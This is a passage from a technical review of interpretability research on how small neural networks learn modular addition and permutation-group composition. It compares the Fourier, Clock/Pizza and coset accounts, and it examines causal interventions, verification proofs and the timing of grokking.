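ReLU(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.41 + 0.50 cos(wa) + 0.50 cos(wb) + 0.54 cos(wa)cos(wb).

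The right-hand side captures 96% of the neuron's variance. An ideal Pizza network, in which attention only averages, has the same neuron. That neuron would pass the 85% threshold, so the polynomial test cannot distinguish the Pizza from the Clock.

Keeping only the sum-direction terms of the neurons reduced the loss by 77%, but this adds little evidence about the neurons, even though it removes most of their variation and so looks like a much harsher test. W_L only scales and adds, so filtering every neuron and then applying W_L gives the same logits as applying W_L and then filtering the result. The test therefore repeats the restricted-loss test, apart from details such as the constants, the skip connection and any neurons left unfiltered.

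The evidence that the ten signals are waves in a + b comes from the fits to those signals, not from the two edits to the ten read-out directions. W_L consists almost entirely of these directions, so deleting what the neurons send along them leaves it almost no input, whatever the MLP has computed. A loss near or above chance was therefore to be expected. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, which means that the small remainder of W_L slightly hurts performance.

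The remaining 79 neurons fit no single frequency well, and Nanda and colleagues left them untouched when they inserted the polynomials. Balcells found that these neurons fire on nearly every input, and tested whether they matter:

| Neurons kept | Loss over all pairs |
|---|---|
| All 512, unfiltered | 2.02 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 filtered to their key frequency, 79 unfiltered | 1.87 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 filtered to their key frequency, 79 dropped | 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ |

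Dropping the 79 neurons multiplies the loss by six, although the network remains almost certain of every answer. The single-frequency account therefore leaves out a small but useful part of the MLP. A neuron that always fires passes on a weighted sum of its inputs and cannot multiply them together. If the 79 neurons carry waves in a + b, those waves must come from attention, and the analysis of the heads implies that they should be at frequencies 35 and 52. The neurons may instead help to cancel ripples that the other 433 produce. Balcells's figures don't show which explanation is correct.

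### Changing a value and predicting the new answer

All of these replacements are predicted to leave the original answer unchanged, so a stand-in can pass because it is numerically close to the component, even if the account of what the component does is wrong. A table of each neuron's 12,769 activations would pass perfectly without explaining anything.

Fits have a related problem, because an internal quantity can correlate with a variable and still play no part in the network's behaviour, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out. Fits are still a common way to identify the Fourier algorithm. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that waves in a + b matched signals in the last layer of a recurrent network with a relative error of less than 1%, and treated this as establishing that the network uses the algorithm.

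An interchange intervention tests a riskier prediction. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, copies an internal value from the source run into the base run, and lets the computation continue. *pyvene* (2024), which describes a software library for such experiments, also calls the method activation patching.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a network adds three numbers, starting with the first two. The base input is (4, 2, 8), with a partial sum of 6 and a total of 14. The source input is (3, 8, 7), with a partial sum of 11 and a total of 18. (The paper prints 9 in place of the 8, but its sums need an 8.) Copying the source's partial sum into the base run should produce 11 + 8 = 19, which is not the total for either input. A network that adds in some other order would not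 be expected to produce 19.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the proposed algorithm give the same output. This score can be low even when ordinary accuracy is perfect. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a small network that computed logical "and" correctly scored 81.25%.

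Swaps also use only values that the network produces on actual inputs, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes. Deleting all the attention heads by setting them to zero instead gives the later layers inputs they never receive in normal use, which may be part of why the loss reached 24.3.

### A worked swap for modular addition

Take (50, 7) as the base, with the answer 57, and (10, 20) as the source, with the answer 30. The Fourier algorithm predicts the outcome of several swaps:

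| Value copied from the source run | Predicted answer | Accounts a success would count against |
|---|---|---|
| The sum signals at all five key frequencies | 30 | The answer also depends on something outside those signals, such as leftover memorised pairs |
| The five key-frequency circles in the embedding of a | 17 | The network identifies a from other parts of the embedding, such as frequency 31 |
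| The neurons tuned to frequencies 35 and 52 | 65 | The neuron groups do not work as separate channels whose scores add up |

In the network, the sum signals are the ten quantities that W_L reads, and each is spread over dozens of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a version of the method for values spread out in this way. It converts the activations to new coordinates that isolate the value, swaps the value, and converts back.

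Copying all ten signals would be a weak test on its own. W_L reads little else, so it would receive nearly the same input as it does for (10, 20), and the model would answer 30 whether or not the signals are waves in a + b.

The second swap is also a weak test in its simplest form. Copying the whole embedding vector of a is the same as running the network on (10, 7), so any accurate network answers 17. The swap becomes informative when the experimenter copies only the coordinates on the five circles and leaves the rest of the vector as it was for 50.

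The third prediction, that the network will answer 65, is the least obvious. The neurons tuned to 35 and 52 now push the output towards 30, while those tuned to 14, 41 and 42 still push it towards 57. An ideal adder with the main network's estimated signal strengths would answer 65, with a logit of about 29, compared with 21 for 30 and 9.5 for 57. The answer 65 is 8 away from 57, a difference that barely lowers its score at frequencies 14 and 42, and it also scores fairly well at 35 and 52. A wrong account would hit 65 by luck about once in 113 attempts, and the test can be repeated many times because any of the 12,769 pairs can serve as base or source.

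A Pizza network would pass all three tests, since it also holds the numbers on circles and adds up scores from separate frequencies. Copying the ten signals between pairs with the same sum, such as (10, 20) and (72, 71), could distinguish it from a Clock. This changes no logit in a Clock, while in a Pizza the answer stays at 30 but the strength of each frequency changes with the difference between the two numbers. Comparing the logits of the two pairs directly would give much the same information.

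A swap would be most useful between attention and the MLP, because that is where the accounts differ. Copying only the products at 35 and 52 should change the answer to 65 if the network relies on the products from attention, and leave it at 57 if the MLP does all the combining. This is difficult in practice because a head writes its averages and its products into the same directions, as the formula for its output shows. Separating them takes a Fourier filter over all input pairs, and the network does not reach the edited state by itself.

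Similar experiments are easier to find for related tasks than for modular addition. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) replaced the output of individual attention heads with their output on another prompt and measured how much the network's predictions changed. This identified a small set of heads, mostly in the last layers, that could handle ordinary exponentiation. Such an experiment locates the heads that matter, but doesn't test a proposed algorithm by using it to predict a particular new answer.

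*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) comes closer in design, on ordinary arithmetic with carries. It copies a short stretch of internal states from a problem with the opposite incoming carry and measures whether the model shifts towards the digit that the swapped carry implies. It also subtracts the effect of copying states from the same problem, to control for the disturbance that copying causes. The test is exploratory and covers 15 pairs of problems.

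### Group composition

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two members into a third and can always be undone. Another is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, combined by doing one reordering after another. The order matters in S5, unlike in modular addition.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the Fourier account to other groups. Its algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. For modular addition, the matrix for a at frequency w is a rotation through the angle wa. The network supposedly looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the inverse matrix for each candidate c, and takes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. For rotations the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)),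 which is the Fourier algorithm's score for c. A few key representations take the place of the key frequencies, and ablations showed that those components accounted for most of the network's performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same architecture on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort each input into a few classes, known as cosets. They found no evidence that the networks looked up or multiplied matrices, except for the simplest representation, which only records whether a reordering is even or odd. One coset neuron assigns each of the two reorderings a number from −4 to 4. The numbers cancel exactly when the combined reordering puts object 5 in first place, so if the neuron fires, object 5 is not in first place. Twenty-five such statements, one for each object and position, are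 enough to identify any reordering.

The key-component ablations fit both accounts. Mathematically, a function that takes one value on each coset is concentrated on a few representations, even if the network never builds a representation matrix. Deleting those representations would therefore ruin a coset network just as it would a matrix-multiplying one. Ablations leave the same ambiguity between Clock and Pizza in modular addition, but here it had already allowed two research groups to publish incompatible explanations of the same networks.

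Stander and colleagues also removed every neuron that did not respond to cosets, and accuracy did not change in 126 of 128 networks. The number of neurons a network can do without is better evidence of how it implements an algorithm than of which algorithm it uses. In modular addition, for example, Sager and colleagues modified the training rule to spread the same Fourier computation over more neurons, and the networks tolerated random deletions better.

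The more telling experiments changed the networks in ways for which the coset account predicted a particular result:

| Change to the networks | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of the left input's contribution | 0% | 22.39 |
| Reverse the signs of both contributions | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

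The sign changes had the expected effects, because only the cancellation of the two numbers matters. Stander and colleagues emphasize the last row. With the absolute value, a neuron outputs zero only when its two numbers cancel, which makes it a cleaner detector of cosets. They argue that the matrix account would not predict this improvement.

That result is less specific to cosets than it seems. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part only adds a term for the left input to a term for the right input, so it cannot make the two interact. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value removes that part and doubles the |x|/2 part. If this doubled the correct answer's logit lead, a loss of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ would fall to between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 4 × 10⁻¹², depending on how many wrong answers share the remaining probability. The measured loss is in that range. Any mechanism that relied on the |x|/2 part would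 probably improve by a similar amount.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Another way to judge an explanation is by how much computation it saves. Restricted and excluded loss both need the network's logits on all 12,769 pairs, and those logits already show whether the network adds correctly. In 2024, Gross and colleagues proposed turning an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and returns a guarantee about its behaviour. A guarantee that is faster to compute than checking every input, and still close to the network's actual behaviour, is evidence that the explanation captures something real about the network. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still valid but too loose to be useful.

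Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied this standard to constant-attention networks that add modulo 59. They argue that earlier work had left the MLP as a black box, because both the 2023 transformer analysis and the Pizza analysis described its inputs and outputs without explaining how it gets from one to the other. They found that each neuron has a phase φ, the point in the cycle at which it responds most strongly, and that its output weights have a phase of almost exactly 2φ. With neurons spread around the circle, their sum approximates an integral:

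∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), taken over a full circle.

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve. At the four key frequencies of Yip and colleagues' main network, the sum of the rectangles differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. The upper bounds on this error that they could prove from the weights alone were 48% to 70%, below the 100% at which a bound becomes uninformative but far above the measured error. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the neurons' errors cancel. Although these are supposed to be Pizza networks, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their logits and the Pizza formula 86%. Yip and colleagues attribute the better Clock fit to doubled frequencies that make up for a Pizza's weak pairs. A close fit to the Clock formula therefore doesn't rule out an MLP that works like a Pizza.

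Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare the two accounts of S5. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates the correct answer's lead in it, and then bounds how far the real network's logits can stray from the idealised ones. Neither the matrix account nor the coset account alone gave a useful bound on accuracy. They then found that each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors, such as the corners of a regular solid, which the representation's matrices shuffle among themselves. Both accounts had missed this structure, which explains why the networks show traces of both representations and cosets. With the fuller account, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and ran three times as fast as checking every input. The coset account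 had passed its causal tests but was still incomplete by this measure. However, the limits of the proof technique may also explain why that account gave no useful bound, and why even the fuller account did not guarantee 95% accuracy for the other 55% of networks.

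## Later evidence on when the circuit forms, 2023 to 2026

Tests on a fully trained network can't show when its circuit formed. Nanda and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the Fourier circuit grows smoothly for thousands of epochs, and that test accuracy jumps only when weight decay removes the memorised answers. Later work supports gradual growth but gives less support to a sequence of distinct phases, because Fourier features can appear while a network is still memorising, and different measurements give different times for when the circuit forms.

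### Circuit efficiency

Nanda and colleagues only suspected that weight decay drove the change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this into a theory with testable predictions in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They suppose that the network contains a memorising circuit and a general circuit, both of which answer every training pair correctly. In their theory, a circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights.

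Larger logits reduce the training loss, but the larger weights needed to produce them increase the weight penalty. These two effects balance at larger logits for an efficient circuit than for an inefficient one, so training keeps strengthening the more efficient circuit at the expense of the other, even when the training loss is already close to zero. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

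Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. The general table was right on all pairs, while the memorising table was right on the training pairs and confidently wrong elsewhere. Training could adjust only the strength of each table. When the general table needed less weight but learned more slowly, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it needed more weight than the memorising table, test loss never fell. When both learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss.

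The simulation assumes the slow start, so it doesn't explain why real networks take so long to learn the general circuit. Varma and colleagues cite the 2023 progress measures as evidence that real networks learn it slowly. Their theory therefore explains why networks shift toward the general circuit, but it doesn't independently establish when the shift happens.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

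The memorising circuit needs more weight as the number of training pairs grows, but the general circuit does not, so there should be a critical training-set size at which the two are equally efficient. The strength of weight decay shouldn't affect this size, because weight decay penalises both circuits alike.

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers with P = 113. To measure memorisation alone, they trained networks on random labels, which no rule can predict. To measure the general circuit, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric part accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. As the training set grew, memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given logit, while general ones did not. Results also varied widely with the starting weights, and a few memorising networks needed smaller weights than general ones for the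 same logit.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalise, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs until the networks answered every one correctly, then continued training on a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs dropped sharply to near zero. The accuracy curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as predicted. This differs from the forgetting that often occurs when neural networks train on new data, because the researchers only removed data.

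The theory allows but does not require the network to end up with a mixture of the two circuits near the critical size. In the simulation, the squared weight norm needed for a logit lead of w grows as w^(2/κ), where κ stands roughly for the number of layers. Splitting the lead between two circuits therefore takes a smaller squared norm than relying on one if κ is below 2, and a larger one if κ is above 2.

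To look for mixtures, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs each, or 12% to 16% of the total. At least six ended with test accuracy well above chance but well short of perfect, which they call semi-grokking. The one they plot reached 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or passed through several plateaus, before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues speculate that each rise marks a new general circuit that is more efficient than the last but slower to learn. If so, general circuits formed at several points in these runs, not just one.

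The ungrokking result is the stronger of the two because the theory predicted both a sharp threshold and the conditions under which that threshold should not move. The result is also consistent with the 2023 interpretation of excluded loss.

### Competition between frequencies

The theory of circuit efficiency treats the general circuit as a single unit. He and colleagues instead followed each frequency inside each neuron of a simpler network without attention. At a given frequency, the neuron's input weights form a wave with amplitude α and phase φ, and its output weights form one with amplitude β and phase ψ. Early in training, the amplitudes change approximately as

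dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D and dβ/dt = p α² cos D, where D = 2φ − ψ and p is the modulus.

The growth rates depend on the amplitudes, so growth accelerates. D measures the misalignment between the input and output phases, and training drives it towards zero, where cos D is largest. No other frequency appears in these equations, so a small initial difference between frequencies can become a large one. If all the frequencies in a neuron start with the same amplitude, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates. In principle, one could therefore predict each neuron's eventual frequency from its starting weights.

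He and colleagues derived this for very small starting weights, neurons that square their input, and training on every pair. Neurons in that setting do not affect one another early in training, so the derivation cannot fully explain the 2023 transformer. If each of its 512 neurons had settled independently on one of 56 frequencies at random, the chance of even one frequency having no neurons would be about 0.6%, yet the transformer used only five frequencies. Its neurons all take the same 128-number vectors as input, which is a likely reason they settled on the same few frequencies.

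### Two accounts with three stages

To study grokking, He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs for a modulus of 23 and trained with a weight decay of 2. They also divided training into three stages, but these don't match the stages described in 2023.

| | Nanda and colleagues, 2023 | He and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network and data | Transformer, P = 113, 30% of pairs | Two layers without attention, P = 23, 75% of pairs |
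| First stage | To epoch 1,400: the network memorises and weights grow | To about step 2,200: the network memorises, weights grow, and neurons start to favour one frequency |
| Second stage | To epoch 9,400: the circuit grows, test loss stays high, and weights shrink | To about step 10,000: weight decay removes other frequencies, test loss falls sharply, and weights still grow |
| Third stage | To epoch 14,000: memorised answers disappear, test loss falls suddenly, and weights shrink fast | After step 10,000: weights shrink and accuracy creeps towards 100% |

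The 2023 and 2026 accounts use "cleanup" for different events. In the 2023 account, cleanup produces the fall in test loss, while in the 2026 account, the slow final cleanup comes after most of that fall. During the second stage, the weights shrink in the 2023 account and grow in the 2026 account. He and colleagues attribute the growth to the training loss, which larger logits still reduce while weight decay prunes unneeded frequencies from each neuron.

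The larger disagreement is over what the network has learned by the end of memorisation. He et al. plotted the Fourier coefficients of 20 neurons at step 2,200. In each neuron, one frequency already stood out, with noise at the other frequencies. They call this a "perturbed Fourier solution". On this view, the memorising network is a noisy version of the final one, not a separate circuit that training later replaces.

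This supports the idea that the final frequencies are visible early, as does the main 2023 network, where two of the five key frequencies appeared in the embedding by epoch 200. But networks with a modulus of 23 and this many neurons use all 11 available frequencies, so the early pattern shows which frequency each neuron will keep. The larger transformer also has to discard 51 frequencies.

In the 2026 run, test accuracy was around 70% by the end of memorisation, but nearly all of this came from memorisation rather than early generalisation. The network adds the vectors for a and b before doing anything else, so it gives (3, 8) and (8, 3) the same answer. In a random 75% split, about 72% of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set. The network failed completely on the test pairs whose mirror image it had not seen.

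Differences in setup probably explain much of the disagreement. In the 2023 experiments, networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised without a delay, so memorisation and circuit formation should overlap at 75%.

### The Fourier fraction

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measure the hidden neurons directly. They run the network on all p² pairs and record each neuron's activation. They then average each neuron's activations over the pairs with the same sum, and subtract the neuron's overall average. If H is the full table of activations, the Fourier fraction is

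A_H = ‖P_add H‖² / ‖C H‖².

P_add H is the averaged table, C H is the original table with each neuron's overall average subtracted, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared entries. The fraction is the share of the neurons' variation that depends only on (a + b) mod p. It is 1 if every neuron responds only to the sum and 0 if none responds to the sum.

For this calculation, the experimenter has to know that the answer depends on a + b, but not which key frequencies the finished network will use. This is because averaging over pairs with the same sum keeps the sum directions of every frequency. Multiplying all the activations by the same number doesn't change the fraction, so larger activations alone can't raise it, whereas larger logits can lower restricted loss.

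A network that has fully learned modular addition can still have neurons in which the share of variation that depends on the sum is well below 100%. If a neuron applies ReLU to a wave in a plus the same wave in b, most of its variation depends on a or b separately, and by our calculation only about 11.4% depends on the sum. The output weights can combine many such neurons so that the unwanted terms cancel, leaving logits that depend almost entirely on the sum. This may be why Balcells found that sum directions accounted for nearly all the variation in the 2023 network's logits but only 10% to 20% of the variation in its neurons.

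### Generalising while the loss is flat

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on 80% of the pairs for a modulus of 31. They had used earlier development runs to choose the settings and the period to examine, updates 4,500 to 12,000. During that period, every network answered every training pair correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%.

| Quantity | Update 4,500 | Update 12,000 |
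|---|---|---|
| Fourier fraction | 0.018–0.020 | 0.115–0.116 |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 0% | 91.7–98.4% |

The final fraction is close to the ideal neuron's 0.114. This may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests the neurons had nearly reached their single-frequency form.

The loss was flat at about 1.5, whereas in the 2023 run it was near zero. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% for the correct answer, which is enough to rank it first among 31. Unlike ordinary optimisers, the training rule also uses a gradient step of fixed length, however small the gradient. The weights can therefore keep moving even when this barely reduces the loss, which makes it easier for features to change while the loss stays flat.

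Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested whether the neurons already contained enough information to generalise by fitting new output weights to the training pairs alone. They used these weights only for measurement and never put them into the network. The refitted output first scored 90% on held-out pairs at update 6,500 in every run, while the networks' own outputs reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665. In these networks, useful features formed thousands of updates before the output weights could use them.

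The Fourier fraction can also rise without any new features. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove a theorem about a network that starts from specially constructed weights. In the idealised run behind the proof, one group of neurons already carries a weak but correct signal and stays fixed, while other neurons decay, including a group that spoils the answers on held-out pairs. Held-out accuracy goes from 0 to 100%, and the Fourier fraction rises by about 0.1, because the unrelated activity shrinks. The construction is artificial, with over 515,000 neurons for a modulus of 101, but it proves that cleanup alone can produce the whole jump. Neither a jump in accuracy nor a rising fraction is therefore enough to show the circuit was growing at the time.

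### A closer comparison with the 2023 transformer

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also trained ten one-layer transformers with P = 113, in nearly the same layout as the 2023 network. They trained on 20% of the pairs, with which the 2023 network had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. All ten generalised, and the runs ended after 9,300 to 14,000 updates. The training rule was different, so the result doesn't cleanly test whether the 2023 run only needed more time, but it shows that the general solution can be learned from that many pairs.

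These transformers allow the most direct check on restricted loss. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan restricted the network's logits to the eight frequencies with the most energy on the training data. The restricted logits reached 50% accuracy on held-out pairs about 700 updates before the intact network did. Refitting the output weights with the same eight frequencies gave a similar lead. They conclude that the restriction removes memorised terms, as Nanda and colleagues argued in 2023.

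The agreement supports the 2023 order of events, in which a general signal is in place before the network's answers benefit from it. This evidence also depends less on hindsight, because the frequencies are chosen using only training data. But a lead of 700 updates in runs of about 10,000 is short compared with the 8,000 epochs between the first rise in excluded loss and the jump. The two intervals measure different things, since excluded loss rises as soon as the network relies slightly on the circuit, while restricted accuracy reaches 50% only when the circuit can answer half the pairs.

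Without the frequency filter, the refitted output reached 50% about 1,200 updates after the network did, the reverse of the order in the simpler networks. The fitting method treated all 56 frequencies equally, while the transformer's internal vector contained only 7 to 13 of them at that point. The method used to read the features can therefore affect whether they seem to form before or after the network generalises.

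The training loss rose by a median of 33% while accuracy rose on held-out pairs whose mirror image was not in the training set. The increase in loss depended on a trained number that scales all the logits and slowly shrinks. When this number was held fixed, the loss fell as accuracy rose. Two-layer networks also generalised, but they later began to make mistakes on training pairs, and none of the ten met the criteria.

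### Why training finds waves

These measurements don't explain why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* offers an explanation based on the training data. When the weights are small, the gradient depends mainly on simple statistics, such as how often each b occurs with each answer c for a fixed a. For a = 3, c is always b shifted by three places, so the table of these frequencies is a shift matrix.

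Shifting a wave by any number of places changes its phase but not its frequency. In linear algebra terms, waves are the common eigenvectors of all the shifts. The gradient therefore acts on each frequency separately. This result doesn't assume that Fourier waves matter, whereas He et al. started by writing the weights as waves.

For one neuron and one frequency, let u, v and w be the wave components of its weights from a, from b and to the answer. Ignoring phases, u then changes as

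du/dt = Cwv − λu,

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. Similar equations hold for v and w. The growth term is a product of two small numbers, so decay dominates unless the starting weights are large and well matched enough. Weight decay acts as a survival threshold, which most neurons fail to cross. The survivors grow rapidly at one dominant frequency.

The derivation covers only early training on nearly the full dataset, but the experiments show the expected pattern. The networks had two layers and trained on 80% of the pairs, a tenth of which had random wrong answers. Most neurons shrank towards zero, while the few that grew had most of their weight on one frequency. These neurons grew as accuracy improved, so neuron size did not signal the improvement in advance in these experiments.

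The random answers test whether a network must lose its memorised answers before it can generalise. With a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, the network scored nearly 100% on the clean training pairs, the wrongly labelled ones and the test pairs, so it had learned the rule while keeping the memorised wrong answers. With 5 × 10⁻⁴, it generalised and lost the wrong answers. Cleanup can therefore leave many memorised answers in place, as long as they don't cause errors on other pairs.

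### Whether weight decay is the only cause

Without weight decay, the same kind of network fitted all its training data, including the wrong answers, and scored zero on the test pairs. The 2023 transformer also never generalised without weight decay. But Power and colleagues had already seen grokking without it, and Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though less strongly, and so adds to the effect of weight decay. Weaker decay would then delay generalisation but not always prevent it.

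*Seeking an "Effective Loss" for Grokking in Modular Addition* (Liu, 2026) lists six runs without weight decay that reached 95% test accuracy after 400 to 9,200 epochs. These runs are weak evidence against weight decay as the cause of grokking, because Liu doesn't report whether the networks memorised the training data first. The earlier observations are still the main evidence that weight decay is not strictly necessary. Varma and colleagues' suggestion of a second cause remains untested.

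### What each measure can date

The measures start to change at different times partly because they look at different parts of the network.

| Measure | Event it can date | What the experimenter needs to know | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | The output contains a usable general signal | The key frequencies | Before the network's own test accuracy rises |
| Excluded loss | Training answers start to depend on that signal | The key frequencies | From epoch 1,400 in the 2023 run |
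| Fourier fraction | Neurons respond more to the sum | That the answer depends on a + b | Over the same period as the rise in accuracy, in the networks with P = 31 |
| Refitted output | Neurons contain enough to answer unseen pairs | Correct answers for held-out pairs | Over 3,000 updates before the network with P = 31, but later than the transformer unless filtered |
| Sparsity of the weights | Neurons settle on one frequency | That waves are the right basis | During memorisation in the network with P = 23 |

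In both the 2023 transformer and the 2026 ones, performance on the restricted logits improves before test accuracy does, which is the best-supported part of the original dating. The sparsity of the weights can change even earlier, but a neuron that favours one frequency helps with addition only if its phase and output weights are also right. The measurements therefore all show that some general structure exists before test accuracy jumps, but they give different times for when the circuit is complete.

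Predicting when test accuracy jumps is harder. In one run in the setting of He and colleagues, Liu tried a score that combines the size of each neuron's waves with how well their phases match. The score peaked at epoch 9,400, and test accuracy first reached 95% at epoch 10,400. But the score grows with the fourth power of the weights, so its peak may mostly reflect when the weights stopped growing. A version that corrects for size was already near its maximum long before. Weight size alone correlated better with test accuracy (0.94) than the score did (0.85). Liu doesn't claim that the score explains or precisely predicts grokking.

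Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose their period in advance, and all 20 new networks generalised within it. But they based that period on earlier runs with the same settings, not on the Fourier fraction, and such runs vary little. With their theory, Varma and colleagues can predict from the size of the training set whether a network will eventually generalise, but not when. They don't explain why the wait grows so steeply as the training set shrinks.
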